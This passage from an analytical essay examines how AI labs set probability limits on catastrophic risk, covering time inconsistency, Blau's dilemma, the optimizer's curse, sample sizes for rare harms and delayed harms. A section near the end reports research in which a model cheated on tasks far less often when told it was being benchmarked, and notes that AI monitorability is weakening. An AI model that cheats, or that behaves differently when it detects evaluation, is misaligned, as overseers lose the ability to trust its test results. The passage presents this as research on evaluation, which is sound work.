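| Which harms | Damage to critical infrastructure, of any size | Four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation) and others the company identifies |
| To whom | Not stated | The public and society as a whole |
| Over what period | One year | Not stated |
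| Across which decisions | Unclear whether one model or all models | All systemic risks from one model |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Not stated |
| How much | 10% | The company decides |

The code requires companies to add up the risks within a model, which most of their own frameworks don't. It doesn't require them to add up the risks across models or companies, so ten models could each have an acceptable overall risk while their combined risk is unacceptable.

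A complete limit for the imaginary lab might be that, in any calendar year, all its models together, including stolen copies, must have at most a 1% chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people anywhere in the world who would have lived if the models had not existed. If releases are the only source of risk, this allows the same 2.24 releases a year as before. If the 1% had to cover ten years, the lab could make only 0.71 releases a year. If five identical labs had to share the one-year limit equally, each could make one release a year.

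## Whether the plan stays consistent as time passes and evidence arrives

A yearly limit applies to a plan as it looks when the lab adopts it, say in January. By June, some of the possibilities the plan allowed for have happened, others have been ruled out, and new test results have arrived. A plan that met the limit when it was adopted can therefore break it later, even if nobody has made a mistake.

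### A plan that breaks its own limit

Suppose the imaginary lab, with its risk limit of 1% a year, estimates a 10% chance that it will have built an unusually valuable model by June. It plans to release that model immediately, at a 10% risk of severe harm. If it doesn't build the model, it will do nothing dangerous all year. In January, the risk for the year is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the plan meets the limit.

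When the model arrives, releasing it carries a 10% risk, which a 1% limit applied at that point forbids. If the lab releases the model anyway, it knowingly takes ten times the risk its policy seems to allow. If the lab holds the model back, it was never going to carry out the January plan, and it gave up other releases for nothing.

The lab could also use whichever argument suits it. If the valuable model arrives, it appeals to the January plan and runs the 10% risk. If not, it appeals to a new limit and runs a 1% risk on something else. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%, nearly double the 1% limit. An auditor who looked at either decision alone would still find a justification for it.

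This problem doesn't normally arise unless there is a limit on the plan as a whole. Most methods for solving step-by-step decisions rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the remainder of a best plan must itself be the best plan from the point the decision-maker has reached. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the principle can fail when the decision-maker must keep the average frequency of bad events below a limit.

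*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through an example from Haviv (1996) in which a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. There is a 50% chance that the process ends up somewhere that earns nothing and keeps it in bad states 20% of the time, whatever the decision-maker does. Otherwise, the decision-maker chooses between earning $10 and $20 a period, and the $20 option means spending 10% of the time in bad states. Someone who started at that choice would take the $20, because 10% is under the limit. But when the plan is made at the beginning, taking the $20 would bring the average to 15% (half of 20% plus half of 10%), so the only plan that meets the limit takes the $10.

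Haviv's plan is stricter at the halfway point than a fresh limit would be, while the lab's plan is looser. The same formula covers both. If L is the limit on the whole plan, p the chance of reaching a particular branch and q the average risk in all the other branches, the plan can allow this much risk in the branch:

(L − (1 − p) × q) / p

| Branch | L | p | q | Risk the plan can allow there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
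| The lab builds the valuable model | 1% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Haviv's decision-maker reaches the choice | 12.5% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| A gambler wins the lottery | 30% | 1% | 20% | 1,020% |

The lottery comes from another example in Chong and colleagues' paper, with 1% standing in for the tiny chance of winning. The gambler wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. A limit above 100% restricts nothing, so under the best plan the winner squanders the money. Winning was so unlikely that going broke afterwards barely affects the expected share. This is the worrying direction for AI, because a limit on the whole plan restricts a lab least in rare situations, and a sudden jump in capabilities might be one.

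Haviv would fix this by requiring the limit to hold along every path the process might take. The lab would then have to decide in January to rule out the June release. It would still be going as fast as the limit allowed, but the stricter limit would slow it down, and in some cases no plan would qualify. Haviv's own example is such a case, because there is a 50% chance that the process spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the decision-maker does. Chong and colleagues therefore argue that a limit should cover only what the decision-maker can control, which would let Haviv's decision-maker take the $20. That is reasonable, but it would give a lab a motive to classify awkward risks, such as theft of its models, as beyond its control.

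### Blau's dilemma

If the safety limit has to hold after every possible test result, a lab can be better off not knowing the result. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) described this problem for decision-makers under a chance constraint.

Suppose that going fast is worth 10 to the lab and going slow is worth 4. Going fast carries a 0.8% risk, within the 1% limit, so the lab goes fast and expects 10. Someone then offers it a free test. The test gives a warning 5% of the time, and after a warning the risk of going fast is 10%. Without a warning the risk is about 0.32%, since the two results have to average out at 0.8%. The lab has to go slow after a warning, so with the test it expects:

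0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7

Under the lab's policy, the test looks like a loss of 0.3, even though it is free and accurate and cuts the overall chance of harm from 0.8% to 0.3%. The policy doesn't count that reduction because it treats each risk only as a pass or a fail.

In Blau's own example, perfect information was worth even less than partial information. The same is true here with a weaker test, one that gave a warning only 0.5% of the time. That test would leave the lab 0.03 worse off. A perfect test, which showed for certain whether going fast would cause harm, would give a warning 0.8% of the time and leave the lab 0.048 worse off.

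The lab would want the test if its first estimate of the risk were above the limit. At an estimate of 1.2%, it would have to go slow, with an expected value of 4. If it ran the same test, 95% of the time there would be no warning, the estimate would fall to 0.74%, and the lab could go fast. Its expected value would again be 9.7. A limit therefore encourages a lab to run tests that might clear a model it would otherwise have to hold back, and discourages it from testing a model that already passes.

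Information normally can't hurt in this way. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) sets out the standard definition of information's value, in which a decision-maker may respond to a result however they choose, including by ignoring it. A limit that applies after every result removes the option of ignoring a warning.

Whether a chance constraint has this effect depends on which probability it limits. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, had already distinguished constraints on total probability, calculated before any results come in, from constraints on conditional probability, recalculated once some results are known. If the lab's 1% limit refers to total probability, the lab can go fast whatever the test shows, because the total risk of that plan is still 0.8%, and the test does not leave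 it worse off. But the lab would then be going ahead after a warning, knowing that the risk was 10%, as it did in June.

| Rule | What the lab does after a warning | Overall risk with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% limit on total probability | Goes fast | 0.8% | 0 |
| 1% limit after every result | Goes slow | 0.3% | −0.3 |
| No limit, with harm priced at 100 | Goes slow | 0.3% | +0.2 |

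A lab that counts harm as a loss of 100, instead of capping the probability of harm, expects a net value of 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 without the test and 9.7 − 0.3 = 9.4 with it. It is the only one of the three labs that would want the test.

### The conflict with expected utility

Maximizing expected utility means choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices satisfy a few conditions acts as if they were doing this. One condition, the independence axiom, requires that if A is better than B, then an even chance of A or C is better than an even chance of B or C, whatever C is.

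A lab that follows a risk limit can violate the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is combined with the same chance of a third outcome. Suppose the lab has a 1% risk limit and can choose between a fast option worth 10, with a 0.9% risk, and a safe option worth 4, with no risk. Both meet the limit, so the lab prefers the fast one. Now suppose there is an even chance that the government will order the lab to deploy a different model in an emergency, at a 1.5% risk, in which case neither option goes ahead. Counting the possible order, the overall risk is 1.2% if the lab plans on the fast option and 0.75% if it plans on the safe one. Only the safe option now meets the limit, so the lab has to prefer it, although neither option has changed.

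Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that any violation of independence leads to situations where the decision-maker turns down free information. Suppose the lab could wait to hear about the government's order before choosing. If no order came, it would take the fast option, because the 0.9% risk is below its 1% limit. But the lab can foresee this, and today it puts the risk of that plan at 1.2%, which is over the limit. It would therefore rather commit to the safe option before hearing any news. Haviv's example has the same structure, with the unavoidable bad outcome in place of the order.

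Not everyone accepts that this makes the lab irrational. Wakker acknowledges that the economist Maurice Allais and the philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the premise that choosing before an uncertain event should be equivalent to choosing after it. Before the event, a decision-maker can reasonably care about the whole range of possible outcomes, including those the event will rule out. A regulator who wants few catastrophes across an industry thinks this way.

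Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that people who violate independence don't always turn down information. It can depend on whether one chance event affects both options or each option has its own. The government's order is a single event that affects the lab whichever option it picks, so Wakker's argument applies here.

Another commentator, David Kelsey, described someone who refuses a cancer test because a positive result would stop them from buying medical insurance. Kelsey set such cases aside because the information takes away options. The warning in Blau's dilemma likewise takes away the option of going fast. If a regulator imposed the limit, a lab that cared only about speed would be shrewd to avoid the test. Avoiding it is much harder to defend if the lab chose the limit to avoid harm, since the test would help it do so.

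Expected utility also requires continuity. If one option is better than another, adding a small enough chance of something worse must not change that. But if a lab goes as fast as a 1% limit allows, any added chance of a riskier outcome makes its plan unacceptable. The decision theorist Irving LaValle, who also commented on Wakker's paper, found independence compelling but thought continuity much more doubtful when outcomes have an ethical aspect. A defender of limits could accept that a sharp cut-off breaks continuity and still be troubled by a rule that discourages testing.

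### Replacing the limit with a price

In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) criticized Blau for moving from a particular model to broad philosophical objections without explaining the connection in detail. They had invented chance constraints with Gifford Symonds to help Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule its heating oil. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in extreme weather it sometimes couldn't, and others then had to take emergency measures. Charnes and Cooper wanted a way to write down a policy that would hold almost always.

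Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared this method with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the decision-maker can pay to take corrective action later. An oil company, for example, might buy emergency supplies at a high price during a cold spell. They concluded that chance constraints were "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that the critics' example contained an error. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan and his co-authors called this a side issue that left their conclusions intact.

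With a penalty on harm, the lab no longer has a reason to avoid testing, because the test's value is never negative. After a warning, going fast is worth 10 minus a tenth of the penalty, so the lab slows down if the penalty is above 60. Below 60, it goes fast anyway and the test is worth zero. However, someone has to choose the penalty, and people will disagree about what it should be. Recourse is also a poor model of a catastrophe that no later action could put right.

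A lab that weighs speed against a penalty for harm is no longer maximizing speed subject to a limit. Decision theorists argued over a similar point in 1987. R. Jagannathan had restated chance-constrained problems using a utility function, and information then no longer had negative value. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the restated problem was not equivalent to the original, so it didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, offered a counterexample to LaValle's reasoning. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reconsidered the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. LaValle's objection holds for the imaginary lab, at least. No penalty makes its test worth −0.3, so a lab that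 uses a penalty must be solving a different problem from one that applies a limit after every result.

The lab might try to keep to the limit by replacing it with a penalty for risk, set in January and used for the rest of the year. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) explains why this falls short. The right penalty depends on where the lab started as well as on the limit, and a plan made later with the old penalty need not meet the original limit.

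A penalty for harm and a limit on risk can work together if the penalty alone is usually enough to keep the lab within the limit. With a penalty of 100 for harm, the lab slows down after a warning even without a limit, so adding a 1% limit after every result changes nothing, and the test is still worth 0.2. The limit causes trouble only when it holds the lab back, which tends to happen under a policy of going as fast as the limit allows.

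### Keeping a ledger of risk

Another repair keeps the limit but treats it as a budget. If the lab has run a 0.4% risk by June, it has about 0.6% left for the rest of the year. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves, for limits on total expected cost, that once the remaining budget is treated as part of the current situation, the best plan needs no other information about the past. This takes more computation, because the planner has to consider every possible remaining budget in every situation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves a related result for chance constraints, that the probability of exceeding the budget from any point on depends only on the current situation, the remaining budget and the time.

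Subtracting past risk from the budget isn't enough to make the January plan work, because the plan's 10% risk is more than any balance the lab could have left. The ledger also has to divide the budget among branches in advance. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a method for this. At each step, the decision-maker chooses an action and assigns a "risk-to-go", or allowance, to every situation that might come next. The current risk and the combined allowances must fit within the current limit. The lab would assign 10% to the branch with the valuable model and nothing to the others, for an average of 1%. If it reached that branch in June, it would use the 10% allowance instead of starting again at 1%.

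This is still maximizing speed subject to a limit, and the plan no longer contradicts itself. It also stops the lab from reaching 1.9% by switching arguments, because the allowance in the other branches is zero. But the lab has to justify a 10% risk by pointing to things that might have happened and didn't. The method in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) makes this dependence explicit. It restores consistency only if decisions take account of the whole probability distribution of situations as well as the actual one. A ledger with unequal allowances fails a stricter standard that Chong and colleagues quote from the optimization theorist Alexander Shapiro, under which decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur.

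Inspectors would need to see the ledger too, because they couldn't tell how much of its budget a lab had left by examining its models. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which one action uses none of the budget and another uses all of it, but both lead to the same situation. A risky action in that situation is allowed only if the first action was taken. Similarly, two labs could have identical models and safeguards, but only one of them might have enough budget left to release.

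If a lab published its allowances in January, outsiders could at least object to the 10% entry before it mattered. They could also insist on a maximum for any single branch, which would slow the lab somewhat but keep it from concentrating its risk in rare situations. But a lab can't assign allowances to developments it hasn't foreseen, and in AI these may matter most.

### Risk measures built to be consistent

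The lab could instead change how it measures risk, but a poor measure can lead to wasteful plans. Chow and Pavone show this with a limit on variance, which measures how widely total costs are spread. In their example, a decision-maker has an even chance of paying 0 or 10 at first, then pays another 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the plan that meets it is to pay 20 in the second round after paying 0 in the first. This wastes 10 to make the total always 20.

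A measure that is consistent over time works backwards from the last step. It finds the risk in each situation that might arise, treats that figure as a cost, and then finds the risk of ending up with those costs. For costs Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂, with ρ₀ and ρ₁ measuring risk one step ahead:

total risk = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂))

Suppose the lab measures risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (CVaR), counts a severe harm as a loss of 100 and sets a limit of 80. If it calculates CVaR once over all cases, the plan of going fast whatever the test shows has a CVaR of exactly 80, because 0.8% of cases lose 100 and the rest lose nothing, so the plan meets the limit. If the lab instead works backwards, it calculates a CVaR for each test result and then takes the CVaR of those values. The plan's CVaR is 100 after a warning and about 32 without one. Warnings occur in 5% of cases, so the worst 1% all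 have a value of 100, and the overall CVaR is 100. With this method, the lab would reject the plan before the test as well as after a warning.

The repair makes the lab slower and the limit harder to understand. A plan with a 0.8% chance of harm gets the same score, 100, as one that is certain to cause it. The repair doesn't solve Blau's dilemma either. If the lab skips the test, going fast scores 80 and passes, with a value of 10. If it takes the test, it has to slow down after a warning, so the expected value is 9.7. The lab is still maximizing speed subject to a limit, but the limit is no longer on the probability of harm.

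A consistent measure may not be enough to make the plan consistent. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) proves that such measures lead to consistent choices when the decision-maker uses them to rank plans. But this may not hold when the decision-maker uses them as a limit. Chow and Pavone cite a result that a problem can remain inconsistent even when both its objective and its limit use consistent measures, which is why they add the risk-to-go ledger. Haviv's example shows this, because he limited an expected frequency, and expectation is a consistent measure.

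A lab that wants a limit to hold after every result can deal with Blau's dilemma more directly by giving up the choice of whether to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy did something like this by fixing the points, measured in computing power and months, at which the company would test its models. The lab would still go as fast as its limits allowed, but those limits would now include a duty to run the test. In the example, that duty lowers the lab's expected value by 0.3 every time, so someone else would need to check that the test could produce a warning.

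## Whether rare and delayed harms can be measured in time

A duty to test protects people only if the tests can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. This can take an enormous number of tests when the harm is rare, and when the harm is delayed, the lab may not get the results until after it has released several more models.

### How many clean tests a limit demands

Suppose each trial of a system has the same probability p of causing a severe harm, and one trial's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a lab can ask how large p could be and still have a 5% chance of producing such a good record:

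(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1%, a lab needs about 300 trials without harm. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the lab needs about 30,000. If one trial causes harm, the lab needs about 470 trials in total to show that the risk is below 1%.

A model whose true risk is within the limit can still fail such a test. One with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

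The imaginary lab's limit is harder to test because it covers a whole year of use. Suppose customers give its models N tasks a year, any of which might cause a severe harm. A 1% yearly limit then allows a risk of 0.01/N per task. To show that it is within the limit, the lab has to run 300 × N test tasks without a severe harm, which is 300 times its customers' yearly use, whatever N is.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA examined this problem for systems such as flight controls. They considered a program that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years for one failure, and one failure would give only a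 poor estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers can instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

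Testing faster than real time helps if the software receives few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, software that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to meet the standard, while software that receives one a month needs only 16 days. AI agents that work around the clock in thousands of copies are much closer to the first case. Someone also has to decide whether each output was harmful, which can take longer than producing it.

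Another approach is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail in the same run only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that two versions could share a fault that appears once in 10 million hours, which a century of testing would probably miss.

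Butler and Finelli disliked both options they saw, which were to accept a much lower standard or to stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

A 1% risk is relatively easy to test if someone can run the trial 300 times, but nobody can run a year of AI use 300 times to see how often it ends in catastrophe. Labs therefore test for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping to make a weapon. They can repeat those tests as often as they like, but they still need an argument to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the abilities they find.

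### When the argument might be wrong

That argument may be less reliable than the number it produces. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. If a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is:

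P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and his co-authors think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

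If the imaginary lab makes two releases a year, it calculates a risk of 0.8%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its safety case has a serious flaw, and a 10% risk of severe harm if it does. The overall risk is:

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.72%

The lab is well over its 1% limit. Even if a safety case put the risk at zero, the overall risk would still be 1%, which is the entire limit.

One objection is that a flawed argument could just as easily have overestimated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but if an argument puts a risk close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. An estimate of 0.8% could also be corrected downward, so the direction depends on how high people would think the risk was without the safety case. Someone who would put the risk at only 0.5% if the argument failed would revise the estimate down slightly.

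A second, independent safety case lowers the overall risk substantially. If the lab has two such cases that both give a risk of 0.8%, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. The overall risk falls to about 0.89%, back within the limit. But two safety cases that rely on the same test results aren't independent, because a fault in the tests would undermine both.

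### Why the plan that passes is riskier than it looks

A lab that uses risk estimates to choose a plan will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated, even if the errors are honest and can go either way. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated, on average, even if no estimate is biased. *Optimizer's curse*, an online forum entry, reproduces the paper's simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than the estimate.

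Now suppose the imaginary lab compares several plans, each with a true risk of 2%, and its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of two.

| Plans compared | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one plan seems to meet the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.35% | Almost 100% |

If the lab compares ten plans that all carry twice the permitted risk, it will probably find one that appears to pass comfortably. The more plans it compares, the safer the best one looks. This happens even if nobody distorts the numbers.

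A lab that goes as fast as its safety limit allows is especially exposed to errors in estimating risk. It looks for the fastest plan that passes, and a fast plan that is too dangerous can pass only if the lab has underestimated its risk.

The same thing happens when the lab has only one number to estimate. If the 0.2% figure in the running example is typically off by a factor of two, the lab will go too slowly half the time and too fast half the time. These errors don't cancel out, because an estimate half the true figure leads to a 2% risk, one point over the limit, while an estimate twice the true figure leads to a 0.5% risk, only half a point under. On average the lab runs a risk of about 1.27% while reporting 1%.

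### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker already knows about similar options. Suppose the lab's past plans had a typical risk of 2%, with a spread of a factor of two around it. A new estimate of 0.7%, itself typically off by a factor of two, deserves the same weight as that history. The corrected figure is the geometric mean of the two:

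√(0.7% × 2%) ≈ 1.2%

The plan that seemed to pass now fails. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a 2007 paper by the post's author that took a similar approach, using a hierarchical model. The correction matters less when one option is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a note correcting the simulated figures in their original paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. The correction is difficult for AI labs to make because they have few past plans whose true risk anyone knows.

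Control engineers have a method that accounts for the choice of plan from the beginning. In the scenario approach, developed by Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi, the designer draws random scenarios and picks the best plan that causes no harm in any of them. Suppose the lab only has to choose its speed, and each scenario has a speed above which harm occurs. The lab draws N scenarios and adopts the lowest of these speeds. The chance of harm at that speed exceeds 1% only if none of the N scenarios came from the most dangerous 1% of possibilities, which has probability 0.99ᴺ. With 299 scenarios, that probability is just under 5%.

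That is the same number of trials as before, but the guarantee now covers the plan the lab chose. A plan with more adjustable parts needs more scenarios, about 470 for two parts and 1,570 for ten, and the method requires that any mixture of two acceptable plans also be acceptable. Scenarios must also appear in the sample as often as they do in reality. An engineer can measure how often strong winds hit a bridge, but nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of the ways people might misuse a new AI model.

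The amount of data the lab needs also depends on how much room it has under its limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many observations it takes to find a nearly optimal plan that keeps to a limit in a constrained Markov decision process. The number grows in proportion to 1/ζ², where ζ is how far the safest available plan falls below the limit, so halving ζ quadruples the data needed. They proved that no method can avoid this growth.

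Similar arithmetic applies to checking a single plan against a 1% limit:

| True risk | Trials needed for an even chance of showing that it is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 1,100 |
| 0.8% | About 6,700 |
| 0.9% | About 27,000 |

Going as fast as the limit allows would put the lab at a true risk of exactly 1%, where no number of trials is enough to show that it has kept to the limit. If it aimed for 0.5% instead, it could make 1.58 releases a year rather than 2.24, but it would have a realistic chance of showing that it had kept to the limit. The lab needs the unused half a percentage point to be able to check its risk, though an outsider might see it as wasted speed.

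### Tests that models can recognize

More trials help only if they resemble real use. AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if severe harms followed the same pattern, 300 clean tests that seemed to rule out a risk above 1% would rule out only a risk above about 5% in real use, and running thousands more tests of the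 same kind wouldn't correct this error.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may be why the one line telling Fable 5.2 what the benchmark measured had such a large effect.

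OpenAI has begun tracking the gap directly. This is a sensible way to correct its tests for behaviour that occurs often enough to observe in real use, but it can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

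Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss. Typically one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research organization within the British government. In May 2026 its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight might degrade. In its pre-release tests, AISI then tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. By December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

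Some dangers now also arise before the usual tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices labs use to manage risk.

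So a faster lab may have worse measurements as well as less time to act on them. Suppose the imaginary lab can run 1,500 trials a year and divides them equally among v releases. Each release gets 1,500/v trials, and if they are all clean, the upper bound on its risk is:

3 / (1,500/v) = 0.2% × v

This is the running example's figure for the risk of each release, so 2.24 releases a year is the fastest pace at which the lab can show that it meets the 1% limit, even if its models are much safer. To double its pace, it would need four times as many trials, or 6,000 a year. If its newer models were also better at recognizing tests, it would need different tests as well.

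### Harms that arrive late

A test before release can reveal a harm that takes years to develop only if it detects some early sign. Suppose a model with a dangerous flaw causes its first visible harm 18 months after release. At 2.24 releases a year, the lab will have released about three more models by then. If they share the flaw, four dangerous models will be in use instead of one.

The delay also makes a clean record less reassuring. After two years the lab has made four or five releases, but only those from the first six months have been in use long enough for the harm to appear. If a lab speeds up its releases, an even larger share of its models will be too new for the harm to have appeared.

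Drivers have a rule for a similar problem, which is never to go so fast that they can't stop within the distance they can see to be clear. If u is the car's speed, t the driver's reaction time, a the rate at which the brakes slow the car and d the distance the driver can see, the rule is:

u × t + u²/(2a) ≤ d

The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the distance covered while braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car doing 90 km/h needs about 82 metres to stop. At 85 km/h it needs 75 metres, and at 50 km/h about 35.

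Häggström's comparison with driving near the Grand Canyon in fog leaves out how far the driver can see. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is enough if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, but useless if the driver can see only 10. People who agree that the canyon is dangerous could therefore disagree about whether to stop the car because they disagree about how far ahead the driver can see.

For an AI lab, the distance it can see is its tests' estimate of how much more capable its models could become before they reached a dangerous level. In the earlier example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the tests triggered at 396 units of effective compute and the danger level was 600. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the lab would have about two months to finish its assessment and stop, or about one month if it grew a hundredfold. But the lab's reaction time, which includes confirming the result and persuading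 its leaders to act, may not shrink at all. Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period would add time for warnings to arrive, though it is short compared with an 18-month lag.

The imaginary lab could apply the driving rule by limiting the combined risk of all releases too recent to have revealed their harms. With a lag of τ years, it has v × τ such releases, each with a risk of 0.2% times v. To keep their total risk within 1%, it needs:

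0.002 × v² × τ ≤ 0.01

| Time before harm appears | Further releases in that time, at 2.24 a year | Releases a year under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 2.24 |
| 18 months | 3.4 | 1.83 |
| 5 years | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| 10 years | 22.4 | 0.71 |

The lab's original limit, which covers one calendar year, is therefore strict enough only if harms appear within about a year.

Discounting later losses pushes a lab in the opposite direction. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss ten years away counts for 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39%, of its size, and one twenty years away counts for about 15%.

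Discounting delayed harms can change a lab's pace a great deal. A lab that weighs speed against risk, and counts a severe harm as a loss of 100 releases, makes 2.5 releases a year at a risk of 1.25%. If the harm comes ten years later and the lab discounts it at 10% a year, it counts as a loss of only about 39 releases. The lab's best pace then rises to 6.5 releases a year and the risk to 8.4%, although the harm would hurt just as many people. A budget for expected harm loosens in the same way if the lab discounts the harms it counts against it.

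Discounting makes sense for money, because a company can invest what it has now and pay for the damage later. Discounting deaths is much harder to justify, and no investment could compensate for human extinction. A lab can discount its revenue but not the deaths its models might cause, or it can limit the probability of a severe harm regardless of when the harm would occur.

### Whether to learn by waiting or by using

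If people don't yet know how harmful a technology is, they may learn more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy that adopts a new technology sector by sector while learning about its risks. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological progress should lead to slower adoption. Companies left to themselves get the pace wrong because they don't bear all the damage. Applying one rule to every sector helps but doesn't fully correct this.

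*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If regulators learn about harms only when people use AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, so regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as a reversal of the precautionary argument.

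Their main disagreement is about whether society learns of a technology's flaws through the passage of time or through use. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology has a hidden flaw, and that a flaw would have a 50% chance of appearing in each year of learning. After one year of learning with no sign of a flaw, the chance that one exists falls to 11%. After three years it is 3%, and after five it is below 1%. If learning takes only time, society can use the technology very little for five years and then adopt it with some confidence. If learning requires use, the chance is still 20% after five years of waiting, and society has gone without the benefits and learned nothing.

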